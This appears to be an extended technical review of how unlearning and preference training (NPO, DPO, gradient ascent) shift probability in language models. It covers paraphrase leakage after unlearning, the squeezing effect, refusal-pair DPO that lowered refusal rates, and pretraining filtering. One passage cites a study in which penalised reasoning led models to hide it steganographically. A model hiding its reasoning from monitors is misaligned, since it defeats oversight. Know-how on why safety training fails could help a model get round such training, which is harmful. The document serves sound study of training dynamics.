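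English is also a fair guess, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the paper's other examples have the same weakness because much of the answer can be inferred from the question. Any model could work out that a book called *Modern Diets and Global Health* is about diets and health. A question about another book by the invented author Xin Lee Williams is a better test because the title, "The Village That Vanished", would be hard to guess. After unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B gave its original answer a probability of only 0.17 but still named the right book.

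Other unlearning methods made the smaller model answer the same question with "The Village That Crumbled" and "The Village That Withered". These titles are also close substitutes, but they are false. A substitute can keep the general idea of an answer without the specific fact the developer wanted to remove, so similarity of meaning is not a reliable measure of leakage.

To find out how common such leakage was, the researchers sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood into the top fifth, the next two-fifths and the rest. Another language model then rated how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The likeliest answers were the closest. After NPO, the model's answers were nearly as close as those in the top fifth, and closer than those in the next two-fifths. The copy trained without the forgotten authors gave much less similar answers. Since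 that copy could guess as well as any other model, guessing can't explain the whole difference.

The researchers also tracked the log-probabilities of these groups during training. The early rise in the most likely group lasted under NPO but eventually reversed under gradient ascent. The model trained with gradient ascent ended up repeating the word "always" in response to every kind of question, including which city the Acropolis is in.

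Some of that early rise would have happened without any pull toward paraphrases. TOFU adjusts its probability score for the length of the answer, so a score of 0.98 is roughly the probability of each token. A twenty-token answer has a probability of about 0.67 at 0.98 per token, and practically zero at 0.06. If all other answers gained the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, each would become three times as likely, which adds about 1.1 to the natural logarithm of its probability. A paraphrase has to gain more than that to count as a substitute in the strict sense.

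The published curves don't separate the effect of rescaling from any other effect, and they group answers by likelihood instead of by meaning. The comparison with the retrained copy is good evidence that content survived unlearning, but much weaker evidence that probability moved toward that content in particular. This difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to remove private facts, because a paraphrase reveals them either way.

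### Forgetting the phrasing before the fact

A simpler explanation for part of this leakage may be that unlearning acts mainly on the wording around a fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. The answers all follow much the same pattern, beginning with something like "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" and giving the name itself, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, only at the end.

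Yoon and colleagues divided the tokens into those of the template and those of the name, and computed

loss ratio = (average loss on template tokens) / (average loss on name tokens)

where the loss is the negative log-probability, so a higher loss means a less likely token. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means that the template was losing more probability than the name. They attribute this to repetition. The questions share one form and the answers share another, so much of the training pushes against the same few phrases.

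The template also makes up most of each answer. Zhai and colleagues found that only 25.5% to 28.2% of the tokens in the TOFU answers carry sensitive information, depending on how many authors the model had to forget. The probability of a whole answer can therefore collapse while the probability of the sensitive words hardly changes. "She mainly writes in English" fits this well, since almost every word of the original sentence has changed except "English". On this explanation, the paraphrase appears because training damaged the usual wording but left the fact intact, and training need not have moved probability toward the paraphrase.

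Yoon and colleagues tested the explanation by having GPT-4o rephrase the questions in the unlearning data so that no single form dominated. The ratio then settled near one, and the model forgot the names in fewer training steps.

Their measure probably exaggerates the imbalance. It relies on teacher forcing, and once the model is given "Basil Mahfouz", the rest of the name is easy to predict. A model can therefore have a low average loss on the name even if it would almost never begin the name itself. With enough unlearning steps, the models did stop producing the names, even without the rephrased questions. Leakage through paraphrase may therefore be typical of moderate unlearning and disappear with more.

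### Penalising the neighbours as well

If paraphrases survive because training penalises only one exact answer, then penalising the paraphrases too should help. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* tries this in two ways. The token-level method replaces the single unwanted token at each position with a mixture:

t = (1 − λ) e + λ q

Here e puts all its weight on the unwanted token, and q is the model's current distribution over its k most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The constant λ sets how much of the penalty falls on q. The sequence-level method has the model write several confident answers to each question and adds them to the text the model must unlearn.

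With both methods, the probabilities of the original answer and its most likely alternatives fell together throughout training. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on a score that combines forgetting with the model's remaining usefulness.

| Authors to forget | NPO | Token-level method | Sequence-level method | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
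| 10% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Penalising the neighbours helped most when the model had to forget 5% of the authors and made almost no difference at 10%. This modestly supports the idea that likely paraphrases are an important route for leakage.

The results on other benchmarks provide less evidence about paraphrases. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, NPO had already lowered accuracy from 64% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the sequence-level method lowered it to 26%. Its main advantage was on a test of general knowledge, where it scored 54% against 44% for NPO. On the Harry Potter books, both new methods brought two measures of memory to zero. A model that had never trained on the books scored 0.14 and 0.30, so zero is lower than a lack of training on them would explain.

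The paper also reports better ratings from a language model that judged similarity of meaning. These ratings are hard to interpret because the printed instructions call for a 5 when the meaning is identical, but the paper treats higher scores as a sign of better forgetting.

It is also unclear why the token-level method works. If the k most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability, q is almost the same as the model's own distribution, and the penalty on the logits reduces to an ordinary gradient-ascent step multiplied by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.2, the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, that step would still raise the neighbours' logits, by a fifth less than ordinary gradient ascent would. Their measured fall probably has another cause, such as weights that similar answers share or the ordinary examples that the researchers mixed into training.

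Whatever the mechanism, lowering the probability of some outputs must raise the probability of others. After the token-level method, Llama 3.2 1B said that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect" and invented a book called "The City That Lights Out". After the sequence-level method, it named "The Streetpiece That Split" and wrote some garbled sentences. Blocking the paraphrases moved probability further away, to fluent inventions and sometimes to nonsense.

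### The probability seesaw

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern at the level of single tokens. They had Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn a set of made-up private facts and compared its five most likely tokens before and after. With NPO, the token previously ranked second became first, while gradient ascent scattered the probability over apparently random tokens.

Xu and colleagues call this the "probability seesaw effect", in which training pushes down the top token, the next-likeliest tokens rise, and training then pushes those down too until the probability scatters. Their comparison shows the end results of two methods rather than successive checkpoints of one. But the sequence is plausible, because the curves in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* show gradient ascent first raising the probability of likely alternatives and later collapsing it.

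The result was different for Gemma-2-2b-it, which had given nearly all the probability to a single token. There was no strong second choice, so the probability immediately spread across many tokens.

Proportional renormalisation can reproduce both patterns. Suppose training lowers the top token's probability to 0.05. If that token started at 0.50 and the second at 0.30, renormalisation raises the second to 0.57, making it the most likely token. If the top token started at 0.98 and the second at 0.002, the second rises only to about 0.10, and most of the probability is spread over other tokens. A second-ranked token moving into first place is therefore not by itself evidence of redirection.

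The two cases suggest a limit to the substitution account. A close substitute can take over only if the language has one and the model already gives it some probability. There are many ways to swear, but very few ways to state a particular street address. When the top token has no close substitute, lowering its probability is more likely to produce a wrong answer or nonsense than a synonym.

### When training supplies the replacement

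Xu and colleagues' own method trains the model to replace private facts with relevant but vague answers, which another language model writes for each fact. Asked how fans can contact the fictional Priya Gupta, the model should mention "conventional electronic communication channels" and leave out her email address.

On the private facts, the Llama-2 model given a replacement to learn omitted or contradicted the protected information in 88% of its answers, and GPT-4o rated its fluency at 4.94 out of 5. One version of NPO protected the information in 99% of answers, but its fluency was only 1.12. Another version, which kept the model closer to its original behavior on other questions, protected the information in 82% of answers and scored 4.65 for fluency. Learning a replacement therefore protected the information more often than the fluent version of NPO, without the other version's loss of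 fluency.

This makes it risky to apply the unlearning results to refusal training. Refusal training also supplies a replacement, which gradient ascent and NPO do not. In the refusal column of the invented example, the near-synonyms lost probability along with the disfavoured word. The frequent paraphrases after NPO are therefore poor evidence that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will paraphrase the harmful answer instead.

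Yoon and colleagues draw a related distinction. They see safety training as covering unwanted outputs with refusals, and unlearning as trying to remove the knowledge itself. But this distinction describes the methods' aims, and an unlearning method hasn't achieved its aim if the model can still paraphrase the fact.

The substitution account is more plausible for requests that the model answers. Lee and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to this case, because its DPO data included preferred answers but none that showed what should follow "Holy". Preference data for a modern chat model has similar gaps, since it can't cover every sentence in which a blunt word might come next. But such a model has also learned a general style of answering, so it may avoid the blunt word by writing a different sentence. A list of next words for one fixed prompt wouldn't show this.

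An experiment by Zhai and colleagues supports this case less than it seems to. When they restricted their unlearning method to the single most likely token at each position, the model's general usefulness fell almost to zero. They explain that probability "easily shifts to synonyms", but they didn't measure where the probability went. A shift to synonyms should make the model forget poorly, but wouldn't obviously make it worse at answering unrelated questions.

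A related finding comes from outside safety fine-tuning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising particular strings in a model's written reasoning led it to use others in their place.

The hardest problem for the substitution account is still to show that substitutes are chosen for their similar meaning and not because they were already likely. In Lee and colleagues' lists, the new first choices had all ranked second or third before training. A better test is to look at words that entered the top five only after DPO. The five such words were "Grail", "smokes", "art", "cake" and "surprises", and only "smokes" keeps the meaning of the phrase it completes.

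## The case that freed probability goes to what the model already found likely, whatever it means

On the prior-likelihood account, "cow" replaced a swear word after "Holy" because GPT-2 already ranked it among the most likely continuations, not because it is a euphemism.

### What one downward push does

Ren and Sutherland derive the squeezing effect from the softmax formula. Suppose training takes one step to lower the log-probability of token t and can adjust the logits directly. Raising t's own logit increases log p_t at a rate of 1 − p_t. Raising the logit of another token i decreases log p_t at a rate of p_i, because token i then takes up more of the shared denominator. A step of size η in the direction that lowers log p_t fastest therefore gives

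z_t' = z_t − η(1 − p_t)

z_i' = z_i + η p_i  for every other token i

Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its token already has. The table shows the result of one step with η = 1 on a vocabulary of four tokens, alongside the result of proportional renormalisation.

| | Before | After one step | Proportional renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised token | 0.50 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
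| Second token | 0.30 | 0.433 | 0.405 |
| Third token | 0.15 | 0.186 | 0.203 |
| Fourth token | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.068 |

The second token gets 76% of the freed probability, compared with 60% under proportional renormalisation. The fourth gets 3.5% instead of 10%.

The effect is stronger when the penalised token was already unlikely. If the same step penalises the fourth token instead, that token falls from 0.05 to 0.014, which frees only 0.036. But the top token rises by 0.079, from 0.50 to 0.579. The other 0.043 comes from the second and third tokens, which fall to 0.285 and 0.122 although training didn't penalise either of them.

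For very small steps, the rule gives an exact condition for another token i to gain:

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_t

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is large when a few tokens hold most of the probability. When the penalised token starts at 0.50, the right-hand side is −0.135, so every other token gains. When it starts at 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.315, so only the top token gains.

Ren and Sutherland prove part of this for a simplified classifier in which training changes only the last layer. The penalised option's probability always falls, and that of the most likely remaining option always rises. Less likely options tend to lose probability, but this isn't guaranteed. In a simulation, they gave a handful of 50 options most of the probability. Penalising the most likely option moved its probability to three others that were already likely. Penalising an option with a probability of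 about 0.00001 raised only the most likely option and lowered all the rest, including those three.

This matters for DPO because its answer pairs often come from people or other models, and the model being trained may assign both answers a low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but DPO often keeps lowering the rejected answer's probability.

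### Alternative answers during training

To see whether language models behave this way, Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probabilities of many alternative answers during training. They trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples at a time from two preference datasets. For 500 of the training questions, the alternatives included ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred and rejected answers, preferred answers to different questions, unrelated sentences, and the preferred answer's words in random order.

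The preferred answer's log-probability rose throughout SFT, from about −130 to −90. Rewordings of that answer rose slightly at first, then fell as the upward push on the example weakened, even though they had much the same meaning. Preferred answers to other training questions kept rising because the model was learning those too. SFT therefore raised the probability of answers to other questions more reliably than that of good paraphrases of the correct answer. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for some hallucinations.

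Under DPO, the probability of every tracked answer eventually fell. The rejected answer became less likely faster than its rewordings did, while the preferred answer declined more slowly than its rewordings. Over the same eight passes through the data, the summed log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63, a larger rise than SFT produced for the answers it was training on.

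These results count against a strong form of the substitution account. If probability moved toward text with a similar meaning, rewordings of the rejected answer should have become more likely, but they became less likely. The test is not conclusive, because ChatGPT wrote the rewordings and the models may have assigned them low probability from the start. A paraphrase in a model's own usual wording could have gained probability without being tracked.

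The rise to −63 also doesn't show that the tokens the model originally favored gained probability. Ren and Sutherland supplied the preferred answer up to each position and counted whichever token the *current* model ranked first. Those tokens need not form a sentence or be the ones the model favored before training. The rise does show that the predictions became much more concentrated, as expected from squeezing.

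Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked a fixed answer instead. They sampled 500 replies to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used the five most likely correct replies as preferred answers and five incorrect ones as rejected answers, and left the single most likely reply out of the training data. DPO raised the probability of the preferred replies and lowered that of the rejected ones, but it also raised the probability of the reply they had left out. This result fits the account better, but it comes from one sum on one small model. The left-out reply may also have shared wording with the preferred ones, which would have raised its probability regardless of how likely it already was.

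Jian and colleagues also offer a theorem that when the preferred answer loses probability in a DPO step, most of that probability goes to the model's likeliest output. The theorem has to assume that the preferred answer isn't the likeliest output, since the same output's probability can't rise and fall in one step. So it doesn't cover cases such as Llama-3-8B's "Yes", which was almost certain before DPO and then lost probability.

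If the squeezing effect comes from penalising answers that are already unlikely, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. The probability of other answers then fell more slowly during DPO, and the predictions became less concentrated. Before DPO, the model trained this way won about 47% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained one. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

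### Falls that squeezing can't explain

Likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable while the training loss improves, isn't always harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

In their simplest experiments, they asked models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They ran one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, and the tokens whose probability rose notably.

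| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no"; forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
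| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The drops in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the tokens that gained notable probability were harmless variants in spelling or spacing, but when the two had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the initial SFT and when they used a different preference loss.

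Squeezing alone can't produce these falls. When both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the downward push on the rejected token adds ηp_i to the other logits, and the upward push on the preferred token subtracts the same amount. The two cancel, leaving a higher logit for the preferred token, a lower one for the rejected token and no change to the rest. If training could set the logits directly, the preferred token would have to gain. (Longer answers are different, because once their wording diverges, the pushes act on different distributions.)

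The explanation has to come from how the network computes its logits. A model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, h. It also has a list of the same length for each token, called the token's unembedding, w_i. The token's logit is the inner product w_i · h, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. DPO widens the gap between two tokens' logits partly by moving h in the direction w₊ − w₋, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

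A toy model in which each unembedding has two numbers shows how this can favor the opposite answer. Let "No" be (−1, 0.2), "Never" (−1.2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 0.2). The first number mostly separates agreement from disagreement, so "No" and "Never" lie close together. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of what they share and leaves (0.2, 0.2), which points more toward "Yes" than toward either of them. The table shows the effect of moving h in that direction from (−0.5, 2) to (0.5, 3).

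| Token | Inner product with (0.2, 0.2) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.16 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Never | −0.24 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Yes | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

"No" has gone from 1.35 to 2 times as likely as "Never", so the DPO loss has fallen. But the probability of "No" has halved, and the model's most likely output is now "Yes".

The toy model keeps the unembeddings fixed. Real training adjusts them too, which pushes "No" up directly and can outweigh the drift toward "Yes". Razin and colleagues' theorem for single tokens therefore doesn't imply that every preferred token will become less likely, only that the fall is larger when the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings are closely aligned, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two.

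Prior likelihood still matters because the inner product determines a token's percentage growth. A token that starts at 0.1 gains far more probability than an equally aligned one that starts at 0.0001. In the toy model, "No" loses probability from the first small step only if "Yes" starts with more than a fifth of the probability of "Never". "Yes" was probably the main alternative to "No" in the real experiments too, since the prompts asked for agreement or disagreement. Those experiments therefore can't show how much of the gain in "Yes" came from the direction of the update and how much came from its higher starting probability.

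The result requires a change to the account, because which words gain probability depends partly on their meaning. Unembeddings reflect meaning to some extent, and the relevant comparison is with the difference in meaning between the two answers in the pair. A word can gain because it resembles that difference, even if it resembles neither answer.

### Refusal training that produced compliance

The same reasoning extends to whole answers. Let g₊ be the change to the weights that would raise the preferred answer's log-probability fastest, and g₋ the corresponding change for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction g₊ − g₋. As Jian and colleagues show, the preferred answer therefore falls when

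g₊ · g₋ > ‖g₊‖²

where ‖g₊‖² is the inner product of g₊ with itself. This happens when the two answers call for similar changes to the weights and the rejected answer calls for a larger one.

Razin and colleagues' centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score has the same form but is easier to compute:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

Here H₊ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred answer, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is zero if the two sums are equal and negative if they are at right angles. It is positive if H₋ points the same way as H₊ but is longer.

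To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a preference dataset, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring group. An earlier measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, barely predicted these changes.

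Some of the score's success may come from the length of the rejected answer. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of the two answers were positive on one dataset, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score whatever its content. The high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length before using it to filter safety data.

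The safety experiment started with two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each request, the researchers sampled two replies from the model and had another model label each as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a scoring model picked the better reply. Both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so DPO was mostly training the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had earlier trained for "No" over "Never".

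Training intended only to increase refusals instead reduced them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training.

This is the account's most important result for safety, but it doesn't fit the simple rule that likely outputs become more likely. Refusal was the most common reply before training, so that rule would have predicted more refusals. The geometry of the pairs explains the result better. Two refusals share most of their content, so subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that has little to do with refusing, and no term in the loss preserves the shared content.

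The researchers fixed this by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant reply tended to have the lowest scores. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did.

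Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of compliant replies. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The result for pairs of refusals is more troubling, because every answer in that data was safe.

Work on this problem continues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for preference losses that avoid driving the probabilities of both answers toward zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats displacement as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

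### From one step to a whole training run

The squeezing rule describes a single training step, but each step changes the distribution that the next one acts on. In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues argue that a one-step result can therefore mislead, especially about methods that also raise the probability of preferred answers. They tested at checkpoints whether each part of the loss moves a model toward the answers it eventually gives, and the results differed by method.

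Under NPO, the downward pushes moved the model toward its eventual answers at every checkpoint, which fits the idea that a penalty can steer a model toward particular alternatives. DPO was less consistent. On prompts from a dataset not used in training, the downward pushes first moved the model away from its eventual answers and only later toward them. In PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning, the downward pushes mostly moved the model away from its eventual answers throughout.

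These findings limit what squeezing can explain but don't refute it. Wang and colleagues measured only movement toward a model's final answers, not movement toward tokens that were likely beforehand. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that probability will end up where a single penalty sends it.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing does shape reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested how often at least one of 128 attempts at a competition problem was correct. The rate did not rise steadily with more training, which they attribute to probability concentrating on a few solution paths. They then alternated GRPO with training on a selection of the model's own attempts, favoring those it had given low probability. For a smaller model, this raised the score on one benchmark by 10 points, to 63.3%.

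The evidence for squeezing here is indirect, because Huo and colleagues counted solved problems instead of measuring where the freed probability went. Rewarding correct answers would also narrow the range of solutions. Squeezing should be weaker in GRPO than in DPO on a fixed dataset, since GRPO penalises answers the model has just produced, which are seldom very unlikely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of Ren and Sutherland's theory, covers GRPO separately because the strength of the push varies from token to token and the training answers change with every update.

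The most direct test of squeezing over a full DPO run comes from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. If the damage comes from penalising rejected answers that are already unlikely, then weakening the penalty on only those answers should prevent it. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

g = σ(50(s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The penalty has half its normal weight when s is 0.10 and less than 1% of it when s is close to zero. (This "gate" acts on the training loss and has nothing to do with the gating account.)

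The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, a small model, trained on a dataset of human preferences.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

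Under ordinary DPO, the preferred answers became less likely and unrelated answers fell even further, while the model's top choices rose by 5.85. A developer who looked only at the gap between preferred and rejected answers would have thought training was going well. With the gate, that gap still grew, but the preferred answers became slightly more likely and the unrelated ones hardly changed.

DPO-Shift weakens the penalty on all rejected answers equally and barely helped, which supports Mouiche and Bahi's explanation. Cal-DPO makes the explanation less certain. It targets a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, and it did nearly as well as the gate without checking how unlikely each rejected answer was. The gate also keeps the upward push on the preferred answer from fading, which could also explain its success. Excessive penalties caused much of the damage, but the table can't show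 that this happened only when the rejected answers were already unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy of training on both answers first did less well in this comparison. It reduced the damage to unrelated answers, but the probability of preferred answers fell as much as before.

### When to expect a synonym, an opposite or a stock phrase

On this account, the model should produce a near-synonym when the penalised word was likely and the next most likely word happens to mean the same thing. The paraphrases that survive unlearning in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* fit this prediction. Lee and colleagues' swear-word lists fit less well, because squeezing, like proportional renormalisation, should keep the remaining words in their original order, yet "cow" overtook "crap" as the next word after "Holy".

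The shared geometry of similar words can explain that reversal, which plain squeezing can't. If "crap" has an unembedding close to those of the penalised words, training that lowers their probability will lower its probability too. The candidates to replace them are then the words the model already found likely, minus some that are too close to the penalised text.

The account predicts that probability will move to an answer with the opposite meaning when the preferred and rejected answers are nearly the same and the opposite answer already has some probability. Pairs of refusals meet these conditions in a model that sometimes complies. A pair in which mild criticism is preferred to harsh criticism might too, since subtracting one from the other could cancel the criticism and leave a direction toward praise. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest this is possible in principle, but they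 didn't test it.

A stock phrase is the most likely result when the rejected answers were already improbable and training on fixed pairs continues for a long time. The top token at each position then gains probability from nearly all the others, and many of these top tokens come from common phrases. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models begin to repeat themselves after DPO. In a chat model, the favored phrase may be the opening of a refusal. Squeezing would then strengthen the refusal, and the first few tokens would look just as the gating account predicts.

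Each of these predictions depends on the probabilities just before preference training begins. Earlier fine-tuning will already have changed those probabilities, so a base model's ranking of alternatives may not predict which ones DPO will favor.

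## Which stage of training moves the words

All three accounts assume that fine-tuning makes a disfavoured word less likely. But the word might already have been unlikely before fine-tuning, because developers filtered the pretraining text or because that text seldom contained it. Comparing a finished chat model with some other model can't show which explanation is right.

### What a series of checkpoints can show

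Some developers release a checkpoint after every stage of training. Let p_k be the probability of a word w in a context c after stage k, with k = 0 for the base model. The total change over all the fine-tuning stages is the sum of the changes at each one:

log p_n(w | c) − log p_0(w | c) = Σ_k [log p_k(w | c) − log p_{k−1}(w | c)]

Suppose the disfavoured word's probability in the invented example falls from 0.50 in the base model to 0.30 after SFT, 0.12 after DPO and 0.10 after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would reveal the fivefold drop, but not that SFT and DPO caused nearly all of it. SFT lowered the probability more in absolute terms (0.20 against 0.18), but DPO lowered it by a larger factor (2.5 against 1.7).

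Three families of open models allow this kind of comparison. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 with checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The two Apertus 1.5 models, from a group of Swiss public institutions, went through SFT, then RLVR, then DPO, and the smaller one had a last stage that trained it to follow a published charter (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The OLMo checkpoints also go far back into pretraining, and Maruyama and Pace used 39 of them to study how one model's internal representation of harmfulness changed.

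Comparing two checkpoints shows when something changed but not why, because each training stage brings in a new method and new data together. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) reports that the SFT data for Apertus include 3.7 million text conversations and about 16,000 refusal-style safety samples. The RLVR data consist of 349,300 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, code and instruction following, with no safety prompts. If refusals rose at SFT and not at RLVR, the reason might be that imitation teaches refusal better than rewards do, or only that the SFT data contained refusals. OLMo orders its stages differently, but comparing it with Apertus doesn't settle the question because its data differ too. Separating the two explanations would take a second training run that changed only the method or only the data.

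### Charged words in pretrained models

In April 2026, Morgin.ai published a measurement it called the "flinch", which is the most direct challenge to the idea that fine-tuning moves the words. The measurement grew out of a failed attempt to make money on prediction markets that pay out according to which words a politician uses. In *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, llmmadness recounts that the researchers fine-tuned a supposedly uncensored model to imitate the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, but the model kept softening her charged words.

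One study put 1,177 charged words from six categories into 4,442 contexts and compared the probability each word received with the probability that seemed warranted. It tested seven pretrained models from five labs. Models pretrained on safety-filtered data gave the charged words only a fraction of the probability that a model pretrained on open data gave them. Removing one model's refusals did not narrow the gap.

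This measurement covers words, not refusals. If it is right, some of the softening that users notice in chat models predates refusal training.

The result for the model without refusals is weaker evidence against gating than it appears. Refusals seldom start mid-sentence, so removing them frees almost no probability for the charged word to regain, whatever caused the gap. The result does show that people who download an "uncensored" model shouldn't expect it to have the vocabulary of a model trained on different text.

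The larger difficulty is the baseline, because no one can observe the probability that a word "deserves". Another model has to supply it, and the two models differ in much besides safety filtering. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) shows how much those other differences could matter. Across more than 1,400 pretraining checkpoints, tested on more than 110,000 tokens of English, three things explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' behavior toward individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. The first two depend on the training text, so a developer who adds more code, mathematics or textbooks will make political insults a smaller share of that text even without filtering any out.

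A set of neutral words would help separate these causes. Suppose model A gives charged words a tenth of the probability that model B gives them. If A also gives equally common neutral words a fifth of B's probability in the same kinds of sentence, only a factor of two is specific to charged words. Without such a control, even a large gap in charged words may be mostly a general difference between the models.

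The choice of contexts can also create a gap. In one of Morgin.ai's examples, a family faces immediate deportation without any legal recourse. After "immediate", a Pythia model's first choice was "deportation" and a Qwen model's was "financial". The models had only the words up to "immediate" to predict from, and families do face immediate financial hardship. "Financial" looks like an evasion only to someone who has read the rest of the sentence, because it makes no sense before "without any legal recourse". The shift would count as a flinch only if it persisted in contexts where the earlier words leave few plausible alternatives.

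Some of the models had also been through post-training (the stages after pretraining), so pretraining filters can't have caused all of their gaps. Testing only models labeled "base" would do little to rule out the effects of similar training, because developers now often mix instruction-following examples and machine-written text into the later part of pretraining.

A controlled experiment would pretrain the same model twice, with and without the filter. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* did this, filtering out knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. It trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered both the main pretraining text (500 billion tokens) and the text for a final phase (50 billion). The best filters brought scores on a test of hazardous biology close to chance, with no notable loss of unrelated knowledge. The filtered models also resisted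 attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

So filtering can produce a lasting change unrelated to refusals. But the experiment measured what the models knew, not how likely they were to use a word, and the filtered models could still work with dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. A filter for insults or political language might have a different effect, because a model can learn a common word from many harmless sentences. The same design, with charged words in place of biology questions, would test the flinch much better than comparing seven models from five labs.

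### Refusals rise, but not at every stage

The checkpoint series are clearer on refusals. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models questions from two large opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Many prompts told the model to imagine being a citizen of one of these countries. The researchers classed 29 of the 864 questions as sensitive, on topics such as same-sex relationships, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

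They scored each answer by its distance from the average human answer:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − human average| / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 scores 0.67 if people in that country averaged 2. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the sensitive questions.

| Checkpoint | Refused | Accuracy of the answers it gave |
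|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
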